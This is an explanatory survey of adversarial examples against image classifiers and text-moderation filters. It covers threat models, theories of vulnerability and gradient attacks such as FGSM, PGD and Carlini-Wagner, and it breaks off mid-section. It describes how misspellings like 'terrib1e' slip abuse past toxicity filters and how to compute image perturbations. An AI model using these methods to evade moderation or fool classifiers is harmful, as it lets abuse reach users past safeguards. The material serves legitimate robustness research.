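# Adversarial examples against image classifiers and text-moderation filters, including printed eyeglass frames

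## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong while a person still judges it correctly. A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. Some classifiers name the object in a photograph, some match a face to an identity, and some estimate whether readers would find a comment abusive. The alterations include faint changes to the pixels of an image file, eyeglass frames with a printed pattern, and a swapped letter in an insult. Spam filters were among the first targets, and by 2004 researchers had shown that simple filters had this weakness. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to exploit it in neural networks.

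### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used pictures of clothing in 10 categories. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, which range from 0 for black to 1 for white. The study's neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in stages, and about 50,000 adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how much each one counts. The network produces 10 raw scores, one per category. A standard formula converts the scores into shares that sum to 1, and the category with the largest share is the prediction.

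Training requires a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the network is. Durgule used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the share the network gives to the correct category. For a picture of a coat, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives "coat" a share of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the share is only 0.01.

A gradient is a list of numbers that give how fast the loss would rise or fall if each of a set of quantities changed slightly. In training, those quantities are the model's parameters. The training program works through thousands of labelled pictures, computes the gradient, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, while leaving the pictures unchanged.

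An attack runs the same calculation on the other half of the problem. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker computes the gradient for the 784 pixel values, then moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. In their simplest forms, with θ for the parameters, x for the picture, y for its correct category and L for the loss, the two steps are:

- Training: θ becomes θ − η · ∇θ L(x, y, θ)
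- Attack: x becomes x + α · sign(∇x L(x, y, θ))

Here η and α are small step sizes, ∇ is the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. The attack changes only the picture, not the network.

### From a comment to a score

Unlike an image classifier, a text filter must first convert its input into numbers. It splits a comment into pieces called tokens, looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary, and replaces it with a list of numbers learned in training. A network then combines the lists to produce a score. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial service that returned one confidence value for "abusive" and one for "non abusive", which summed to 1. Google's Perspective returns a toxicity score, which estimates how likely readers are to find a comment abusive.

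Misspellings take effect when a filter splits text into words. Many older filters had a vocabulary of whole words and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" entry. Li and colleagues point out that a dictionary covers a tiny part of the strings that a keyboard can produce. "Terrible" is one of about 209 billion possible eight-letter strings, so almost any misspelling of it is outside the vocabulary and gets the same entry as gibberish.

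Newer models cut words into smaller pieces. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many text classifiers build on, splits a comment at the spaces, then breaks up each word by repeatedly taking the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of what remains. *Noisy Text Data* (Kumar, Makhija and Gupta, 2020) shows real output in which "nature" is a single piece, but the typo "natuee" becomes "nat", "ue" and "e". The piece "nat" has its own learned meaning, and the three pieces do not combine to mean "nature".

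The same thing could happen to "terrible". Spelled correctly, it is one token, which the filter has learned to associate with complaints and insults. With the digit 1 in place of the l, "terrib1e" might be split into "terri", "b", "1" and "e" (an illustration, not real output). A person can read the altered word almost as quickly, but the filter receives four fragments instead of the token it learned.

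In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) corrupted sentences at random and found that, at the same rate of corruption, changing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. According to *TokSuite* (2025), typos tend to harm models that keep whole words as single tokens more than models that always use smaller pieces.

Reading single characters seems to help a model more against random noise than against an attacker. Tao and colleagues found that a character-level model, which has no larger units for a misspelling to break up, was more robust under random noise. But when Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested misspellings picked by an attacker in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, the character-level and word-piece models did worse than the whole-word model. An attacker can do little to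 a whole-word model except turn words into "unknown", but every edit gives the other models a different input, so the attacker has many more things to try.

### The formal definition, and how to measure a change

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, give the usual definition. Let f be a classifier that produces a score for each category, and let x be an input whose correct category is y. A change δ (delta) is a successful adversarial perturbation if

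argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The first part means that the highest-scoring category for the altered input is wrong. The second means that the size of the change, measured by a stated rule, is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. Researchers set ε low enough that no change within the budget should alter the right answer, because the formula itself doesn't require that a person's judgement stay the same.

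The size of a change to an image is usually measured in one of two ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 size is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255. Image files usually store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets an attacker change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range.

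The L-infinity and L2 rules permit quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 3,072 values per picture. Changing every value by 8/255, as the L-infinity budget allows, gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that RobustBench sets for the same pictures. An attacker with that L2 budget can change one value by half its range if the others stay the same, but the L-infinity budget forbids a change that large to any value.

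Budgets also differ between collections, so a robustness figure means very little without its budget. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, while Durgule allowed changes of 0.1 and 0.2 on the clothing pictures, or roughly 25 and 51 steps out of 255.

None of these rules matches human perception well. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a very large L-infinity change that nobody would notice. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits poorly represent real threats, but defend them as a minimum test. They argue that a classifier that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, while passing is much weaker evidence that it will withstand them.

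Distance is even harder to measure for text than for images. A letter can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel's brightness can, and *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) treats how to define the distance between two words or sentences as an unsolved problem. The common substitute is Levenshtein distance, the number of character replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one string into another. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) sets a budget of k such edits. But the number of edits is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. One edit turns "not" into "now", and *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) cites a case where changing a single character made one word into another and an image generator drew a different object. Putting a space between all the letters of an insult takes many edits but leaves it legible.

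Edits to text are also visible, and Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of what should count as an adversarial example. Researchers therefore add rules about which edits are allowed. Pruthi and colleagues allowed changes only to the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because readers cope well with those. Li and colleagues replaced the distance limit with a requirement that a similarity score stay above a threshold. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) lists another possible rule, that the text must look unmodified, and adds that this depends on the setting, since people who download a pirated PDF know that someone has altered it and don't care. Abusive comments are probably closer to the pirated PDF, because an insult with a 1 in it is still insulting and the sender loses nothing if readers notice the change.

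### What attackers know and what they want

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a standard vocabulary for these attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or has no access at all. If the service returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. The search is harder if the service returns only a category, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker with no access can build adversarial examples against a different model and hope that they also work on the target, which is called transfer.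 Many cases fall between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

Few real attackers have access to the parameters of a company's model. Researchers still run white-box tests, which assume this access, because they want to know how the model performs in the worst case and because, as Carlini and colleagues argue, a defence should not depend on its design staying secret.

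An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong category, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong category that the attacker chose in advance. In face recognition, these are called dodging, where the system fails to identify the wearer, and impersonation, where it identifies the wearer as a chosen other person. Targeted attacks are harder because, with 10 categories, only one outcome counts as success instead of nine. The distinction disappears for a filter with only two categories, "abusive" and "not abusive", and most attackers only want to get abuse through.

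### Noise, mistakes and tampering

Random noise also changes an input, but in an adversarial example an attacker chooses the change. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. *Adv-BERT* (2020) compared random and targeted typos in film-review sentences, which BERT classified as positive or negative with 92.9% accuracy. One typo in a randomly chosen word lowered accuracy to 86.1%. One in the word with the most influence on the model lowered it to 69.0%, and one in the least influential word lowered it only to 91.7%. Targeting influential words helped only when there were few typos. With seven per sentence, random typos lowered accuracy slightly more.

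BERT made ordinary mistakes on about 7 in 100 of those sentences before anyone altered them. Careless typing falls between a mistake and an attack, because it alters the text without any intent to fool the model. When Kumar and colleagues replaced 5% of characters with neighbouring keys at random, BERT's F1 score on film reviews, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.93 to 0.79. So when a misspelled insult gets past a filter, the misspelling alone is weak evidence that the writer meant to evade it.

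In data poisoning, an attacker inserts or changes training examples, which gives the finished model faulty parameters. Someone who makes an adversarial example manipulates only the input to the finished model.

### Counting successes

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images right, and an attack within the budget then flips 540 of those 900. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs classified correctly, is 90%. Robust accuracy, the share still correct under the attack, is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%. The attack success rate is 540 out of 900, or 60%, counting only images the classifier originally got right, as *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) does. Some researchers use a different denominator, so it is worth checking. *RobustBlack* (2024) favors the success rate for comparing models, because a low robust accuracy may come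 from a classifier that was poor before the attack. Robust accuracy and the attack success rate generally add up to 100% only when clean accuracy is 100%.

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no change within the budget causes an error. Finding it exactly is computationally intractable in general, so researchers estimate it by running an attack. A successful attack proves that the input is vulnerable, but a failed one may have missed a harmful change. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods instead prove a lower bound, which is often far below the accuracy measured with attacks.

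Worst-case accuracy can sometimes be measured exactly for text, because the possible edits are finite. Pruthi and colleagues could try every permitted one-character edit. For two-character edits, they kept the most damaging first edit and searched only for a second, so their figure was an upper bound on worst-case accuracy.

### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain, at least in simplified models, why small changes are enough to fool a classifier. Laboratory attacks on image files show that a particular classifier fails under stated conditions, and tests of defences show which ones still work once the attacker knows about them. Physical trials include the effects of printers, lighting and cameras. Tests of live services cover systems that people use, though the operator can change the system a week later. Finding out whether anyone outside research uses these methods requires looking at what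 real attackers do.

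## Theory: why small changes can reverse a classifier's decision

Researchers still disagree about why adversarial examples exist. The first suggestions after 2013 were that neural networks are extremely non-linear, or that they overfit, meaning they learn chance features of the training examples. Later explanations include the large number of input values, the use of patterns that predict the right answer but are easily disrupted, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and the huge number of meaningless images that a network confidently assigns to each category.

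### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two categories according to whether the total is positive or negative:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants to raise the score. Raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights makes every change push the same way, and each one contributes ε times the size of its weight. No other change within the budget does more, so the largest possible shift is

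ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If a linear classifier has n input values, changing each one by ε in the direction that raises the score increases the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights, ignoring sign. This increase grows with the number of input values, even though no single value changes by more than ε.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 1/255, a single brightness step, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Under the standard formula for turning a score into a probability, that is enough to raise a classifier's confidence in a category from 5% to 95%. If the attacker chose the direction of each change by flipping a coin, most of the changes would cancel out, and the typical shift would be 0.01 × √150,528 ÷ 255, or about 0.015, which is 388 times smaller.

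This explains why random noise does so little harm and why training on it is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits with random noise added, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about the same as a network trained without noise. Simple linear classifiers failed as the formula predicts. The error rate of one that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel moved by a quarter of its range in the chosen direction.

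Deep networks are not linear overall, but designers build them from parts that behave linearly over much of their range because such networks are easier to train. If this linearity explains adversarial examples, a single step along the signs of the gradient (the fast gradient sign method) should fool these networks, and strongly non-linear models should resist better. Goodfellow and colleagues observed both effects.

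A large number of inputs isn't enough by itself to make a classifier vulnerable, though. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) cites experiments in which linear classifiers did not always suffer from adversarial examples. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) derives the conditions for them when the true rule is also linear. If the classifier's boundary matches the true one exactly, any change that flips the decision also changes the right answer, so there is no adversarial example. Adversarial examples appear when the input is closer to the classifier's boundary than to the true one, or when the angle between the two boundaries is large.

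There is also evidence against the linear account of deep networks. Many networks compute a function made of flat pieces joined at creases, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a way to find every crease along a straight line through the input space. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, with more creases in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, which may be too strong, since a surface with many creases can still slope the same way throughout. But Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) add in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one large step, whereas on a truly linear network one step would be the best possible attack.

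### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The linear account does not explain why training should produce so many small weights that an attacker can exploit. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an explanation using artificial data. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and many weak features, say 10,000. Each feature equals 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is nearly useless for predicting the label, because its sign matches the label's only 51% of the time.

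Averaging 10,000 features shrinks the noise from a standard deviation of 1 to 0.01, while the signal stays at 0.03. The signal is then three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side, so the average classifies 99.87% of inputs correctly. If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.06 against the label, the signal becomes −0.03 and accuracy falls to 0.13%, even though 0.06 is tiny compared with each feature's noise.

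Tsipras and colleagues also gave each input one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate, and stays so under any shift smaller than 1. They proved that, for these data, no classifier can have both this robustness and the higher accuracy of the average. If clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ and the strong feature equals the label with probability p, robust accuracy against the 0.06 shift is at most δ × p/(1 − p).

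The reason is easiest to see for a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. In unaltered data, the strong feature contradicts the label for 5% of inputs, and the weak features indicate the correct label in those cases. Since the classifier errs on only 1% of all inputs, it must get at least four-fifths of those cases right. Under attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite category, so they contradict the strong feature for 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is correct. The classifier can't distinguish these inputs from the earlier cases, so it still follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time. It therefore gets at most a fifth of these inputs right, and its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

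More training data would not help, because the theorem covers even the best possible classifier. But the theorem assumes data for which no classifier is both accurate and robust, and nobody has shown that photographs are like that. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes similar artificial data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, but ordinary training still fails to find it. So when robust training makes image classifiers less accurate on unaltered images, as it usually does, the loss could be unavoidable or it could be a fault of current training methods.

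Ilyas and colleagues set out to show that real photographs contain such fragile features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With two categories labelled +1 and −1, and E for the average over inputs:

- f is useful if E[y · f(x)] is greater than zero, so that it tends to agree with the label.
- f is robustly useful if this average stays at or above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input.

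A useful feature that fails the second test is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports a main experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories. The researchers made a small adversarial change to each training picture so that an ordinary classifier put it in a chosen wrong category, then labelled it with that category. A picture that still looked like a cat might now be labelled "deer". They trained a new classifier from scratch on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones. When the researchers chose the wrong categories at random, the new classifier got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

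In another version, every category had one fixed wrong label, so all cats were labeled "deer", for example. A model that learned only what a person sees in these pictures would get every test picture wrong. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the nearly invisible changes that also applies to real deer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated both versions and reported accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, respectively.

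This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. If models trained on similar data learn the same fragile features, a change that exploits those features in one model should work on others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-label pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

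Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the adversarial changes also contained faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A simple classifier restricted to such features reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label pictures, so these traces probably account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the fixed-label pictures, it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% result for those pictures is the better evidence.

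*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled pictures even without adversarial changes. Wallace briefly trained a network, collected the 18,768 unaltered training pictures that it got wrong, labelled them with its wrong answers, and trained a second network on those alone, which then got 49.7% of the test pictures right. Wallace interpreted this as wrong labels leaking information about the model that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues replied that, as they had claimed, the leaked information consists of useful features, such as a green background that suggests a frog.

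The most damaging objection to a purely feature-based account is in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). Nakkiran searched for changes that made one network misclassify a picture while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting points, still classified it correctly. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of the examples transferred to a new network, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. A new network trained on the altered pictures also learned almost nothing about the real categories. It classified 2.5% of test pictures correctly, compared with 23.7% for a network trained on ordinary adversarial examples.

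Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile features. Its pictures are almost entirely black or almost entirely white, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear rule can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, but a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels failed when each pixel changed by 0.01. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such flaws exist and said they had never claimed fragile features were the only cause of adversarial examples.

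Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They attacked one network and checked whether the attacks also changed the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting points. At a budget of 1/255, 64% of the successful attacks barely changed the other four networks' outputs, which suggests a flaw peculiar to the attacked network. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so nearly all successful attacks at that budget exploited something the networks had in common.

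It is less clear whether that common element is a property of the photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the fragile features with training methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. The features were much less useful under these methods, and the paper describes them as shortcuts tied to one way of training. The five networks in the 2026 comparison shared a design and a training method, so their agreement can't settle the question.

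### Errors are never far away in high dimensions

Some geometric arguments suggest that no classifier could avoid the problem entirely. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack that searched along the inner sphere still found errors, on average 0.18 away from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

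In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The best way to keep errors far from everything else is to gather them in a cap around one pole, but there is so little surface near the pole that a cap with even 1% of it must reach almost to the equator. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier is correct on a share p of an n-dimensional sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can be no more than roughly

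Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 99% accuracy and 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33 ÷ 22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate of about one in 600,000.

The theorem applies only when the error rate is above zero and the points are spread evenly over a sphere. A simpler network that suited the task, trained on unlimited data, learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples. Real images leave more room for improvement than the spheres do. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images but lay 6.59 away from them on average. The errors of an actual network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away, and this kind of geometry does not explain why they were so much closer than they had to be.

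Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result for pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. It covers every possible classifier, and any category to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures. Take a random picture from that category. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong already or can be fooled by a change with an L2 size of at most ε is at least

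1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U measures how tightly the category's pictures cluster, by comparing their highest density with that of pictures spread evenly over the whole space. If U is 1, the pictures don't cluster at all, and a change of size 1 is enough for at least 99.97% of them, however many pixels they have.

Real pictures cluster a great deal. Suppose a category's pictures used only half the range of each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values and were evenly spread within it. U would then be 2^3072, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18, while the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. The theorem is correct, but it gives no evidence that vulnerability to the small changes used in practice is unavoidable.

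Shafahi and colleagues accept that nobody knows U for real images, and they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed. They also list ways around the theorem. For example, a classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the space, although attackers could then push ordinary pictures into that region. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that many arguments of this kind depend on the classifier making ordinary test errors and on category distributions being concentrated in a particular way, while a few cover classifiers that make no ordinary errors.

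To test whether larger pictures are harder to protect, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones. They proved that doubling the width and height exactly doubles the L2 change needed to defeat every possible classifier. The picture's own L2 size also doubles, so the change needed stays the same relative to the picture. Classifiers with ordinary training still became much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, so this weakness must come from the training. CIFAR-10 pictures were far more vulnerable than enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values, probably because photographs are more varied.

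In more recent experiments, *The Role of Input Dimensionality* found that attacks became easier as the number of input values grew, for both ordinary networks and those hardened against attack. But key assumptions of the geometric theories failed when tested, and the paper concludes that high dimension alone may not explain the vulnerability.

### How much of image space a category covers

Salvatore and colleagues shifted attention from the pictures to the network. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to c with high confidence, usually above 90%:

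{x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

For "cat", the set includes photographs of cats and any pattern of static that the network confidently classifies as a cat. To sample it, the researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%.

They then estimated how many dimensions the samples spread over, using measures such as the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of their main directions. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along a single line, and equals the number of input values if the samples vary equally in every direction. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. For real photographs of a category it was about 10, and a different measure gave about 20. The ordinary network's "cats" therefore vary in far more directions than photographs of cats do.

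A set that extends in nearly every direction should be close to any given point. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the manifold as an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is exact and falls steadily as d rises. The second is an approximation that treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for those of full dimension.

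This derivation shows in a toy model that higher dimension brings the manifold closer, but not that it comes close enough for an invisible attack. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, roughly four times the 1.74 that the usual L-infinity budget allows.

The evidence from real networks is correlational. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks and found that those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds that lay farther from random points. The most robust had a participation ratio of about 250, still 25 times the figure for photographs. For a few of their categories, samples generated from noise were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

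No experiment in the study tested whether lowering the dimension directly makes a network more robust. One network had a robust accuracy of 43% even though its manifold for "frog" had a participation ratio of 3,016, barely below that of an ordinary network. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. Every sample starts as noise, and the search stops once the network is confident. If small changes are enough to make a network confident, its samples will still be mostly noise. Noise varies in every direction, so a high measured dimension could be a result of the network's fragility as much as a cause of it.

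### Do the explanations compete, and do they apply to text?

These explanations mostly combine. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists geometry, fragile features and local linearity as sources of vulnerability, and the example with 10,000 weak features contains all three. Its classifier is a linear average that gives each feature a weight of 1/10,000. The weights add up to 1, so the formula from the linear account gives a maximum shift of 0.06 × 1, twice the signal of 0.03. The features account explains why a classifier would spread its weight so thinly, and the attack needs many dimensions to work.

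The explanations differ on what could be fixed. If a flaw is peculiar to one network, better training might remove it. If fragile features are the cause, a model must give up some patterns that help it classify ordinary pictures. If the strongest geometric arguments applied to real images, no model could avoid the problem. The evidence suggests that fragile features explain much of why standard attacks on image classifiers work. The claim that small adversarial changes are inevitable has much weaker support, because its assumptions do not match real pictures.

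These explanations fit text less well, because letters can't change by tiny amounts. In a simple filter that adds up a weight for each word, misspelling an insult removes that word's whole weight, so the score shifts through one large change instead of many tiny ones.

The idea of fragile features carries over better to text filters. The exact spelling of an insult is a strong sign of abuse, and changing one letter removes that sign. Here people can see the useful pattern, but they also have other ways of recognising the word.

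The closest geometric result is a bound that Shafahi and colleagues proved for attacks that change only a few pixels, by any amount. If a category's inputs each have 100 values and are spread as evenly as possible, an attacker must be able to change at least nine values before the bound guarantees that some inputs are vulnerable. Assuming such an even spread for text would be like treating abusive comments as strings of random characters. Salvatore and colleagues measured only images, but they suggest extending their work to language, where they expect a model to give confident predictions after vast numbers of gibberish sequences.

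## Experiments that attack image files

In the experiments below, researchers edit the pixel values in an image file and pass the result straight to the classifier. These tests can show how badly a model performs in the worst case when the edits stay within a stated limit, but not whether anyone could get those exact values into a working system, which may photograph, resize or compress a picture before classifying it.

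### The first attack on deep networks

One of the two groups that attacked neural networks in 2013 was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change δ that would make a network C assign an image x to a chosen wrong category t:

minimise ‖δ‖² subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve directly, because the network's answer jumps from one category to another and gives no sign of getting closer. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a loss L that falls as the network moves towards t:

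minimise c · ‖δ‖² + L(x + δ, t).

The constant c sets how much keeping the change small matters relative to getting the wrong answer. The researchers ran L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, with different values of c to find the smallest change that still fooled the network.

The L-BFGS attack worked on classifiers ranging from simple one-layer models to deep networks for ImageNet photographs, where people could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. The same altered picture also often fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a different part of the data. The attack was too slow to use on thousands of images during training, and faster methods soon replaced it.

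### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient only once. In a single step, it raises or lowers every pixel value by the full allowed amount, ε, according to the sign of that value's gradient. In the best-known example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the network GoogLeNet classified a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the method changed each pixel value by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

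The networks were also confident in their wrong answers. On handwritten digits, one network made its errors with an average confidence of 97.6%. A CIFAR-10 network got 87.15% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 96.6%. A system that rejected only low-confidence answers would have caught few of these errors.

A single-step attack is a weak test of robustness. When Carlini and Wagner later tried to make a classifier put ImageNet photographs in randomly chosen wrong categories, the single-step attack succeeded 2% of the time, while a version that took repeated small steps succeeded 99% of the time. Researchers now use the single-step attack mainly as a quick check and as a component of stronger attacks.

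### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as a general test. The update is

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇x L(xₖ, y, θ))),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves anything outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. For an L-infinity budget, the projection treats each pixel i separately:

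Π(z)ᵢ = min(max(zᵢ, xᵢ − ε), xᵢ + ε).

Here x is the original image. The attack also sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 255 to 255, because an image file can't store values outside that range. For an L2 budget, the projection instead scales down the whole change until its length is ε.

Here are two steps on a three-pixel image, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 5. The gradients are invented.

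| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 150 | 252 |
| Permitted range | 92 to 108 | 142 to 158 | 244 to 255 |
| Gradient at the original | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Step 1, before projection | 105 | 145 | 257 |
| Step 1, after projection | 105 | 145 | 255 |
| Gradient at the new image | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Step 2, before projection | 110 | 150 | 260 |
| Step 2, after projection | 108 | 150 | 255 |

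The gradient for pixel 2 changes sign after the first step, so projected gradient descent (PGD) starts changing the pixel in the opposite direction. The fast gradient sign method would have left the pixel at a value of 142.

A search that only follows the gradient can get stuck at a minor peak of the loss, so PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and researchers often repeat it from several. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended far apart but reached very similar losses. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss.

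The choice of attack changed the results. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had hardened by training it on attacked pictures (adversarial training). It classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. At a budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing with only the single-step method would have overstated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points.

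### Carlini and Wagner's attack, and a defence that only seemed to work

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong category. Their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x′), −κ).

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for category i. While any other category scores higher than t, f is positive, and the search keeps changing the image to lower it. With κ at 0, f stops falling once t ties with the highest-scoring other category. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until t leads by κ, which makes the network more confident in the wrong answer and the example more likely to transfer to other networks. The attack uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

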